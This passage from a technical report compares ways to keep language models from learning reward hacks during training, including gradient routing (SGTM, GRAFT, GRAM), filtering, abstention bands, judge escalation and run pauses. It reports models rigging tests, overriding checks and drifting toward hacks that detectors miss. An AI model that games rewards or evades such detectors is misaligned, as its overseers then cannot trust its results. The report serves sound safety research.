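|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
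| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. The paper gives its penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The penalty is larger when SGTM is compared with filtering, at about 15 percentage points against the weak filter. This is because the compute saved by filtering was used to train on additional general articles, and the filtered models ended up ahead of the ordinary model. The pattern was similar when Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the unwanted subject.

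A high loss could mean that the model has only suppressed the knowledge. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on data that was half biology and counted the steps until its biology loss matched the ordinary model's. A model treated with RMU, which tries to remove knowledge after training, needed only 50 steps. The weak filter's model needed 325, and SGTM and the strict filter both needed 350. SGTM's initial general knowledge was slightly worse, which could have slowed its relearning. Compared with filtered models that started with similar general knowledge, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter. SGTM's removal was still far more durable than RMU's, which suggests that most of the biology had been in the deleted weights or had never been learned.

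### Missed cases and false flags together

Wikipedia's labels contain errors at an unknown rate. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues returned to the bilingual stories and set both error rates themselves. For each combination of recall and false positive rate, they assigned the corresponding shares of Spanish and English to the act zone and nearly all the rest to the unlabelled pool. They compared the result with a filter that made the same errors and removed everything it flagged.

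At most recall levels below 100%, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did. The advantage was especially large at 40% to 80% recall, where enough Spanish reached the filtered model for it to learn the language. With perfect recall, filtering did as well or better.

SGTM was usually worse at English than the filtered model, but the gap shrank as the detector got worse. This is probably partly because the filtered model trained for less time, since every false flag removed an example that Shilov and colleagues did not replace. A falsely flagged English story is largely lost under either method, because filtering removes it before training and SGTM has the model learn from it in weights that the developers then delete.

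This is the only published sweep of both error rates for a routing method. It covers false routing in the act zone and unwanted examples in the band, but not unwanted examples in the clean zone, where absorption can't repair the error. The clean zone always held 10% of the English stories, chosen with the true labels, so no Spanish reached it however bad the simulated detector was. A real detector's blind spots would let unwanted examples into the clean zone. For SGTM, a clean zone of hand-checked or otherwise trusted examples is therefore safer than one made up of everything below a threshold.

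### When filtering is good enough

Filtering is simpler than routing, and when labels are accurate it remains the baseline that routing has to beat. The case against filtering depends on how accurate labels are in practice. To illustrate the problem, Shilov and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining dataset. They give the precision of its classifier as 44% at 98% recall.

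Those figures in fact belong to a list of 6,178 keywords, the first stage of a two-stage filter. The list had 44.0% precision and 98.2% recall on one evaluation set, and 58.3% and 98.0% on another. The lower precision comes from a set that included web documents the list had already flagged, which makes it a hard test. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 36% of the documents in that set were real targets. The list flagged only 8.42% of documents in the full pretraining data, so real targets can't make up much more than 9% of it. So neither precision figure applies to that data.

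In the second stage, a trained text classifier rechecked the documents the keywords had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold at 0.0105 and removed a document if any part of it scored higher. A threshold that low amounts to a fallback rule of removing every uncertain document. They used this stage only for the last tenth of training, where it cut the share of removed documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

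Even so, neither version showed a loss of unrelated abilities. On the multiple-choice questions that were hardest to guess, accuracy on biothreat-related knowledge fell from 43.2% without filtering to 34.7% with keywords alone and 33.9% with the second stage added, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject. Dropping uncertain examples did little harm here because there was enough other web text to replace them, but a reinforcement-learning batch has no such spare examples.

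Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared routing and filtering with half the labels missing. Their method, GRAM, gives each restricted subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) its own removable module. An unlabelled example updates the core network and all the modules, the same fallback rule as in SGTM. They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of ordinary training that would reach the same loss.

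In a model of 400 million parameters, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects after deletion, against 0.85 for a filter that treated unlabelled text as clean. On everything else, GRAM scored 0.96 and the filter 0.99. So GRAM removed far more of the unwanted knowledge but lost slightly more of the rest. Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, but with complete labels, so those runs don't show whether the advantage with missing labels grows or shrinks with scale. They attribute the advantage to absorption but say they have not tested this directly.

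Routing in GRAM can also be partial. A labelled example always updates its own module, and it updates the core network with a probability developers choose. In a smaller test on children's stories, raising that probability from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97. But it also raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so the model retained more of the unwanted material.

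### One GRAFT step, line by line

Ward and colleagues adapted routing to reinforcement learning in a method called GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to every layer, a retained adapter and a removable adapter. Together, the adapters increase the parameter count of the 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.7%.

1. With both adapters on, the model attempts problems in the target environment, where hacking is possible.
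2. With only the retained adapter on, it attempts a smaller number of problems in an anchor environment.
3. The detector sorts the target rollouts into flagged and unflagged.
4. The trainer computes advantages, leaving flagged rollouts out of the group mean.
5. Flagged rollouts contribute nothing to the retained adapter's gradient and count double in the removable adapter's. Unflagged rollouts count once in both. Anchor rollouts update only the retained adapter.
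6. A modified optimiser updates both adapters.

After the last step, the developers delete the removable adapter.

The group of 16 from the LeetCode example, with its four solutions, two rigged rollouts and ten failures, shows what steps 4 and 5 do. If the detector flags both rigged rollouts, the numbers are:

| Rollout | Advantage | Weight in retained adapter | Weight in removable adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
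| Real solution | +1.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Rigged, flagged | +1.48 | 0 | 2 |
| Honest failure | −0.59 | 1 | 1 |

The rigged rollouts keep their full reward and get as high an advantage as a real solution. The reward gives the model no incentive to avoid the detector, whereas the penalties in Ward and colleagues' experiments pushed models towards hacks that the detector missed.

The changed baseline in step 4 keeps the retained adapter's updates balanced. Flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards. If they counted towards the mean, the 14 rollouts that train the retained adapter would have advantages adding up to −2.58, and the adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Leaving them out gives a mean of 1.36, and the 14 advantages add up to zero. The standard deviation still uses all 16 rewards. If the detector flags the whole group, the trainer falls back on the ordinary mean.

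Step 5 counts each flagged rollout twice in the removable adapter to make up for the masking. A flagged rollout updates only one of two equally large adapters, so without the doubling, masking would halve the overall update towards the rollout's behaviour. Flagging would then slightly discourage that behaviour, much like a weak penalty.

The optimiser needs changing because of how Adam, the standard choice, sets its step size. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of its square, v, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the detector flagged every rollout, the gradient in the removable adapter would double, Adam's estimate of its size would double too, and the division would cancel the effect. Likewise, Adam would scale up the few remaining updates to the retained adapter after masking had made its gradient smaller. GRAFT therefore uses two gradients:

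m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

Here g is the routed gradient, and ḡ is the gradient the adapter would have received if every rollout had counted once. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages change.

The anchor rollouts serve as SGTM's clean zone, because they train the model in the form that the developers will deploy. GRAFT takes them from a separate, trusted source instead of selecting them by score. For an arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues used LeetCode problems that could not be hacked, with 64 anchor rollouts for every 1,024 target rollouts. The detector gives only a yes or a no, so GRAFT in effect has an act zone for flagged rollouts and one very wide band for all other target rollouts, which get the treatment that SGTM reserves for uncertain examples.

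Leaving out the anchors made no significant difference on the arithmetic task, but it reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two of six small test environments and to below the untrained model's level in a third.

### Results with weak detectors

The arithmetic task was a version of *Countdown-Code* with three main ways to hack. The detector caught only one, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. During training, Qwen3-8B used this hack in up to 38% of its rollouts. After the removable adapter was deleted, the model hacked in 1.6% of rollouts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and its solve rate on an unhackable version of the task was roughly 16 percentage points higher. Training both adapters on everything and then deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%, so routing accounted for much of the difference. A simpler method, which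 asks for hacking in the training prompt and removes that request afterwards, did equally well on a mixed set where only half the prompts allowed hacking.

Ward and colleagues consider three explanations, the first of which is absorption. The second is that undetected hacks never became common on this task, because the model already earned full reward from detected hacks and had little to gain from trying others. The third is that the removable adapter may make undetected hacks more likely during training, so that each one produces a smaller update. The second explanation depends on leaving the reward for detected hacks in place, and it can't apply to a fixed dataset.

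The six small environments used SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed", and the detector misses "indeed". Ward and colleagues lowered recall from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 by flagging each detectable hack with a probability equal to the target recall. GRAFT ended with less hacking than a reward penalty at every recall level, and in many cases it cut hacking substantially even at 0.1, but it was often worse at the intended task.

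Recall of 1 in this sweep means catching every hack outside the blind spot, so true recall was lower throughout. The anchors in these environments came from the same hackable task, with a penalty for flagged rollouts, so the results combine the effects of routing and some penalising. The sweep also varied only the missed cases and added no false flags, so it doesn't establish how far a developer could lower the act threshold before routing too many honest rollouts.

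In a larger test, Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded coding attempts, half of which contained hacks. They labelled a random 20% of the hacks, or 10% of the dataset, and left the other hacks in the unlabelled pool, where they made up about 44% of the examples. The anchors were a random 1% of this pool, so some of them also contained hacks.

On 99 new tasks with a prompt that told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30% of tasks, and the same two-adapter model without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also matched the perfectly filtered model's rate of correct solutions. Without the prompt, the results were less clear, because nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks.

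This is strong evidence that routing can work with few labels, but it comes from one training run per method. The labels were also more favorable than a real detector's. The labelled examples were a random sample of the hacking half of the dataset, so they covered the same kinds of hack as the unlabelled ones.

### Where routing fails

The clearest failure came when Ward and colleagues changed which hacks the detector caught. In an environment based on addition, the original detector caught "indeed" and missed answers that used only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When they swapped the two sets, the finished model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap in two other environments mostly left GRAFT's results intact, which they attribute to the detector still catching a substantial share of the hacks there.

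The starting rates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Before training, the swapped detector in the addition environment would have caught at least a fifth of the hacks. GRAFT worked in the question-answering environment described above, which has the same word list and blind spot, and where the detector caught about a fifth of the hacks at the start. The outcome probably depends on how many detectable hacks the model keeps producing during training, and on whether the features they build are also useful for the hacks the detector misses. Recall measured before training doesn't capture either factor. GRAFT often worked with far lower recall when the misses were random, so patterned misses seem to be the greater danger here too.

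Routing can also remove useful skills. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the intended task ends up in the adapter that developers delete. Ward and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested the arithmetic model on other coding problems with differently worded prompts. In four of the five variants, the model barely hacked more than it had before training, and deleting the adapter lowered its performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. A wide band makes this loss more likely because more honest rollouts update the removable weights.

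A third problem arises when hacking replaces honest attempts. In a modified sorting task, the model earned reward by copying out the unsorted list and learned to do so on every prompt, even where copying earned nothing. With no honest attempts in the batch, neither adapter could learn to sort. GRAFT couldn't change this because it doesn't alter rewards. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts. When several detectors are available, Ward and colleagues suggest using some for routing and others for penalties.

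The effect of false flags in GRAFT has not been measured. Suppose the detector in the group of 16 also flags one of the four real solutions. The solution keeps its advantage of +1.59, so the model that produces the rollouts still learns from it, and more solutions of that kind appear in later batches. Only the removable adapter learns from it, not the retained one, and it does so twice over. A few scattered errors should do about as much harm as screening the same rollouts. If the false flags share a pattern, though, the removable adapter could build features for that kind of honest solution and then absorb part of what the model learns from the unflagged ones, which is learning the developers want to keep.

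## Choosing a fallback rule for uncertain examples

The trainer can update on rollouts in the abstention band as usual, leave them out, reduce their weight or send them to a better judge. If too many rollouts fall in the band, the developers can also pause the run. Updating as usual is often acceptable with gradient routing, because the removable weights absorb much of what the model learns from undetected hacks. Penalties and screening lack this protection, so the fallback rule matters more for them.

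| Fallback rule | Treatment of a rollout in the band | Main cost | Likely bias in what the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update as usual | Keeps its reward and full weight | No extra compute, but hacks in the band still pay | Towards hacks with middling scores |
| Leave it out | Contributes nothing to the update or the group mean | Smaller batches, and some problems give no signal | Towards solutions that are easy to tell from hacks |
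| Reduce its weight | Makes a smaller update | A weight to choose and tune | Same direction as the usual update but weaker; a negative weight reverses it |
| Ask a better judge | Moves to the act or clean zone on the judge's verdict | Judge calls and waiting time | Towards hacks that the judge accepts |
| Pause the run | Waits until developers have investigated | Idle hardware and staff time | None during the pause; restarting from old checkpoints can favour runs where the detector merely looks certain |

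Researchers have mostly tested these rules separately and in different settings, so parts of the table are derived from how the updates work.

### Updating as usual

This rule needs no extra computation and keeps every honest solution, including the unusual ones. Its weakness is that hacks are over-represented among high-reward rollouts. In the batch of 256 used earlier, the band held 36 rollouts, of which 8 were rigged. Suppose all 8 pass the grader and a quarter of the 28 honest attempts solve the problem. The band then contains 8 rewarded hacks and 7 real solutions, so hacks make up 22% of the band but 53% of the rollouts the update reinforces. A calibrated score of 0.22 therefore understates the risk, unless the developers calibrate the detector on passing rollouts alone.

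Failed rollouts matter much less than passing ones. In a group where some rollouts pass, a failed one usually has a negative advantage, so ordinary training discourages it whether or not it was rigged. Training could therefore update on failed rollouts in the band as usual and reserve the more demanding fallback rules for those that passed.

### Leaving the band out

Dropping uncertain examples from training is an old practice in computer vision. Faster R-CNN, an object-detection system that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns from a large number of candidate boxes placed over each image. It measures the overlap between a candidate box and a labelled object's box as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A candidate counts as a positive example if its overlap with a labelled object is above 0.7, and as a negative one if its overlap with every object is below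 0.3. Boxes in between contribute nothing to training, except that the best-overlapping box for each object counts as positive even if it falls short of 0.7, so that every object has a positive example.

Uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection (UPS), which Rizve, Duarte and colleagues published in 2021, is closer to a classifier-gated intervention because its scores come from a model. The method trains an image classifier on its own predictions for unlabelled images. In the main experiments, UPS turned a class probability of at least 0.7 into a positive label and one of at most 0.05 into a negative label, but only if the prediction stayed stable when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It left all other predictions out of that round of training.

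Later work in object detection moved away from fixed cut-offs. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2020) set a separate positive threshold for each object, based on the overlaps of nearby boxes, and treated all other boxes as negative instead of ignoring those in the middle. This raised the average precision of RetinaNet, another detection system, from 37.0 to 39.3. The gain can't be credited to removing the ignored middle, because the new thresholds also changed which boxes counted as positive.

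The pseudo-labelling results are more relevant to hard examples. A high fixed confidence threshold discards many images from difficult classes, so FlexMatch (2021) lowers the threshold for those classes. This cut the error rate on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class by about 14% in relative terms. SoftMatch (2023) replaces the threshold with a weight that falls gradually as confidence drops, to keep more data without giving doubtful labels full influence.

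A gate should lose hard examples in the same way. An honest program is more likely to fall in the abstention band if it defines its own test helper, because the helper makes it look more like a rigged program. If the trainer always drops such programs, the model learns mainly from solutions that the detector clears easily. If the developers later retrain the detector on the examples that passed the gate, the detector also misses the cases that would have taught it to tell honest programs from rigged ones.

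GRPO makes this worse by rescaling the advantages of the remaining samples. In the group of 16 with four solutions, two caught hacks and ten failures, screening gives each solution an advantage of +1.58. If three of the solutions also fall in the band and the trainer drops them, the remaining one gets +3.16, so the solution that was easiest to classify has twice the influence it had before. If all four fall in the band, the problem provides no learning signal at that step.

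Faster R-CNN avoids this because it always keeps at least one of the many boxes that cover each object. A reinforcement-learning trainer could do something similar by sampling extra attempts at any problem that loses all its passing rollouts, although those attempts may also fall in the abstention band.

### Reducing the weight

The simplest compromise is to multiply an uncertain rollout's advantage by a number between 0 and 1. At half weight, a hack with an advantage of +1.29 counts as +0.65. The update still makes the hack more likely, but more slowly, and honest solutions in the band also lose half their influence.

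Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the weight separately for each rollout. Their method, SignCert-PO, is for training with a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to grade responses. A wrong grade does most damage when it changes the sign of the advantage, because the update then reinforces a response that it should discourage. The method measures how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip that sign:

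Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the rollout's advantage, h is the list of numbers that the final layer reads for that rollout, and h̄ is the group's average. A small Δ means that a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. The trainer then multiplies the advantage by

weight = 1 − ε / Δ

where ε is the size of error that the developers want to guard against. With ε = 0.2, a rollout with Δ = 0.8 keeps 75% of its weight, and one with Δ = 0.2 keeps none. One with Δ = 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which fully reverses its update.

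Ono and colleagues let the weight go below zero, which reverses an update rather than just shrinking it. They set ε so that a chosen share of each batch, 40% in some runs, falls below it. The method therefore always reverses the most fragile updates in a batch, even when the reward model is right about nearly every example.

The experiments covered summarisation and instruction following, with a separate model judging the results. When Pythia 1B, a small language model, was trained with SignCert-PO, its summaries beat human-written ones 60.0% of the time, against 21.0% for ordinary training with a variant of GRPO. The gain was much smaller with Qwen2.5 3B (91.2% against 89.9%), and there was none with Qwen2.5 1.5B (66.0% against 66.9%). The benefit was largest when the reward model had little training data. When the KL term was very weak, performance collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

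This is good evidence that weighting by fragility can help when a reward model is poor. It is weaker evidence for half-weighting a hack detector's abstention band, because the reversed updates may account for some of the gain. The method also can't detect confident errors. If the reward model gives a hack a high score and a small change would not affect that score much, Δ is large and the hack keeps nearly all of its weight.

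### A penalty that starts at 0.5

When the intervention is a penalty, the developers can also soften the penalty itself. Jiang and colleagues normally subtract 10 times the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, from a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. In one variant they used a hinged penalty:

penalty = 10 × max(0, score − 0.5)

The hinge penalty is zero for rollouts that score below 0.5 and rises steadily above that. It was applied to a self-report probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is given its finished code, a question about whether it responded truthfully, and the fixed answer "Yes".

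The hinge addresses the penalties that honest code receives for small scores. Late in the first 120 steps, the ordinary penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99, about twice the reward for passing. Only 2.9% of these solutions scored 0.5 or more, so most of the penalty came from scores that few people would read as an accusation. The share of attempts in which the model submitted no code rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360.

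The table shows honest passes as a share of all attempts and cheating as a share of passing solutions, both on problems not used in training.

| Penalty from the self-report probe | Honest passes, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest passes, steps 260–360 | Cheating, steps 260–360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Hinged at 0.5 | 34.8% | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
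| Ordinary, after refitting the probe on more complete labels | 32.8% | 3.9% | 26.2% | 0.5% |

The hinge preserved far more honest solutions than the ordinary penalty, but its runs had more cheating late in training. That late cheating rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 14.1% across six runs.

The formula may explain some of the extra cheating. A cheating solution that passes earns 1 − 10 × (score − 0.5), while an honest failure that scores below 0.5 earns zero. Cheating therefore earns more than failing honestly until its score reaches 0.6, even though the penalty starts at 0.5. A penalty that jumped to its full size at 0.5 would close that gap, but it would also penalize honest code scoring just above 0.5 more heavily.

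Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each rollout relative to its group of eight and penalising only above-average scores. By steps 260–360, honest passes had fallen to 2.7% in the three runs they continued that far. A likely reason is that nearly every group has a rollout that scores above average, which is penalised even when all eight are honest. A band with fixed edges can leave every rollout in such a group unpenalised.

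Refitting the probe worked better than either change to the penalty. Most of the additional labels were for failed attempts at cheating that an earlier screening step had never sent to the judge. When a band contains many honest solutions, labelling them and refitting the detector may therefore be a better use of effort than tuning the fallback rule.

### Asking a better judge

Escalation sends the uncertain rollouts to a slower and more accurate judge, then treats each one according to the verdict. In the example batch, 36 of the 256 rollouts would go to the judge. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both honest and rigged rollouts, it wrongly flags about 3 of the 28 honest ones and misses about 1 of the 8 rigged ones. The whole batch then has about 7 false routings and 5 inactions, compared with 4 false routings and 12 inactions for training as usual.

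Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their reward model compares two responses to the same prompt and predicts which one people would prefer. It also produces an uncertainty score that rises as a comparison looks less like its training data. Comparisons that score above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers.

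The researchers first measured accuracy on two collections of response pairs with known answers. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
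| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending about a quarter of the pairs to the judge gave two thirds of the improvement from judging every pair. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share gave only 43%, because the cheap model also made many errors on pairs it was less uncertain about. A narrow band leaves those errors in place even when the judge is good.

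The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, but selecting pairs by uncertainty still worked better than random selection for the same amount of time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared four responses to each prompt and calculated each response's advantage from its predicted differences from the other three. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model's win rate rose from 24.5% before training to 28.1% after training without the judge. It reached 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons were sent to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random. At the smallest budget for judge calls, random selection gave 26.5%, which is lower than the result without the judge. The differences are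 small and each setting has a single reported score, so the training result is much less certain than the accuracy result.

When the judge prefers one response, the trainer treats the verdict as almost certain, so a judged comparison can move the advantage further than an ordinary one. The examples that were most doubtful at first can then have the most influence on the update. This design choice could affect a gate too. If the judge returns a tie, the trainer records no difference between the two responses. A gate needs a similar final rule for rollouts that the judge can't settle, and the obvious choice is to leave them out.

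Escalation also changes which errors the model can exploit. A hack keeps its full reward if the detector scores it in the middle and the judge misses it. If the detector and the judge fail on the same hacks, escalation uses extra resources without stopping the model from exploiting them.

### When a second opinion helps

A detector's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced. For example, a probe may give an uncertain score to a new way of overriding tests that was absent from its training data, although a careful reader would recognise it at once. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible because the case has no settled answer, and competent people looking at the same rollout would still disagree.

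Jiang and colleagues' audit contains examples of the second kind. A human annotator disagreed with their final labels on 9 of 305 coding attempts. Five of those were edits to the test file that the annotator didn't count as shortcuts, and two were borderline cases of code written specially for a visible input. A stronger judge can't settle a disagreement about what counts as cheating, so the developers have to tighten the definition. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents with unclear instructions, where looking up more facts doesn't reveal what the user meant.

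Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn this distinction into a decision rule. They split the cheap model's expected loss into an irreducible part I, which even a perfect judge would incur, and a reducible part R. If α is the cost of asking the judge and β the cost of abstaining, the choices cost:

- Trust the cheap model: I + R
- Ask the judge: I + α
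- Abstain: β

Asking the judge is better than trusting the detector only when R, the reducible part of the expected loss, is greater than α, the penalty for a judge call. Suppose the expected loss is 0.30 and α is 0.10. If 0.05 of the loss is irreducible, asking lowers the total to 0.15. If 0.25 is irreducible, asking raises it to 0.35. The detector's total uncertainty is the same in both cases. For a gate, β is the penalty for whichever fallback rule handles the rollouts that nobody judges, and it also enters the formula for the two thresholds.

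A real judge makes errors too, so the comparison also depends on whether the judge or the model deferring to it is better at the particular case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that deferring helps only where the expert does better than the model that defers. In Xu and colleagues' results on ordinary chat responses, for example, the deferring model alone was right on 95.8% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 alone on 95.5%, but sending only the more uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 98.3%.

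A language-model judge can be worse than the classifier it backs up. Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to detect shortcuts in an agent's submissions. Where the agent could edit its tests, this judge had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.981 for a small classifier that used the agent's activations. The judge also took about eleven times as long. Sending that classifier's uncertain examples to the judge would probably have made the labels worse.

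Separating the two kinds of doubt is harder in practice than in theory. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, to compare ways of choosing 10% of the pairs for extra expert labels. Ranking by estimated reducible doubt removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total doubt. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from 15.0. A gate can't use that shortcut directly because a new rollout has no labels.

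Peale and colleagues found large benefits on artificial data but little benefit on three real datasets, one of them the same collection of sentence pairs. Once they had calibrated the cheap model, ranking by total uncertainty did nearly as well as ranking by reducible loss. Xu and colleagues compared their score, which targets reducible uncertainty, with random selection, so their result doesn't show an advantage over a simpler score either. Developers should therefore calibrate the detector first, then check on a labelled sample whether the judge corrects its errors in the band.

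The judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for that check. Lail asked a language model to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model reported an average confidence of 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 14.8 when the description let it predict almost perfectly. An abstention band based on these scores would have accepted the guesses and sent the cases the model could predict well for review.

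### Pausing the run

The other fallback rules depend on the band staying small. When it grows, the detector may no longer classify the model's outputs reliably, and each rule becomes more expensive or more biased. Pausing stops the updates while developers label a sample of the band and decide whether to refit the detector, move the thresholds or return to an earlier checkpoint.

The trigger needs to allow for chance. In the example batch, 36 rollouts (14%) fall in the band. If rollouts were independent, that count would typically vary by about 6 from step to step. But attempts at the same problem often resemble each other. In the extreme case where all 16 attempts at a problem always land in the same zone, the count would typically vary by about 22. A trigger based on one batch would therefore cause many false alarms, so an average over several steps is safer.

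OpenAI has documented halting a whole run, although an abstention band did not trigger the halt. In August 2026, the company described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring procedures include a rule for alerts that staff can't rule out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. Serious cases go to staff. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false,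 they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a separate mechanism can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

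These controls respond to possible security breaches, where one event can justify stopping. A full abstention band is weaker evidence and builds up gradually, so a slower version of the 30-minute rule would suit it better. The developers could set a limit on the band's average share and a deadline for auditing a sample. They would pause if they couldn't explain the increase by the deadline.

Restarting a run needs a rule too. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. For a gated run, that documentation would at least need to include fresh labels showing that the detector works on the model's current rollouts. Without them, developers who keep returning to old checkpoints until the band stays small may select a run in which the detector now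 scores the hacks as clean.

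## Computing the two thresholds from the costs of error

Every error and every fallback rule has a downside. Once developers have put numbers on these downsides, they can find both edges of the band with a short calculation. Chow published the standard rule for this kind of choice in 1957 and analysed its trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

### Chow's rule for a gate

Let p be the calibrated probability that an example is unwanted, a the cost of false routing, b the cost of inaction and f the cost of the fallback. All three are measured relative to treating the example correctly, which has zero cost. For now, f is the same whether or not the example is unwanted. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) gives the example of a human expert who spends the same effort in both cases.

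The expected costs of the three choices are:

- Intervene: (1 − p)a
- Treat as clean: pb
- Use the fallback: f

The gate should take the cheapest. Intervening is cheaper than the fallback when (1 − p)a < f, and treating the example as clean is cheaper when pb < f. Rearranging gives

intervene if p > 1 − f/a

treat as clean if p < f/b

and the gate abstains in between. Chow's original rule counts both errors as equally bad. With a = b = 1, the edges are f and 1 − f, the form that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the version for unequal errors.

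Suppose a false flag has a loss of a = 1, a missed hack has a loss of b = 4, and a careful human check has a loss of 0.4. The edges are then 0.4/4 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6.

| p | Intervene | Treat as clean | Fallback | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Treat as clean |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Fallback |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 | Fallback |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.40 | Intervene |

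Without a fallback, the gate needs only one threshold, where intervening and treating the case as clean have equal expected cost. This threshold is p = a/(a + b), or 0.2 here. The abstention band is asymmetric around it, extending 0.1 below and 0.4 above.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, since doubling all three moves neither edge. With a flat fee, b affects only the clean edge and a affects only the act edge. If b rises from 4 to 16, the clean edge falls from 0.1 to 0.025, but the act edge stays at 0.6.

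### When a band is worth having

The band exists only if its lower edge is below its upper edge, so f/b < 1 − f/a, or

f < ab / (a + b)

Both Pietraszek and Hu give this limit. It is always below the smaller of the two error costs, so a fallback has to cost less than either error. In the example, the limit is f = 0.8, where the band's two edges meet at 0.2 and the band vanishes.

The same costs apply to the batch of 256 rollouts from the start of the report. The gate's act threshold of 0.5 is slightly too low for these costs, but the comparison still works. The gate makes 4 false routings and 4 inactions and sends 36 rollouts to the fallback, for a total cost of 4 + 16 + 14.4 = 34.4. The yes-or-no gate with a threshold of 0.3 makes 11 false routings and 7 inactions, for a total of 39. Replacing the fallback with ordinary training on all 36 rollouts would raise the first gate's total to 52,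 and intervening on all of them would raise it to 48.

### Fallbacks that only look like a third action

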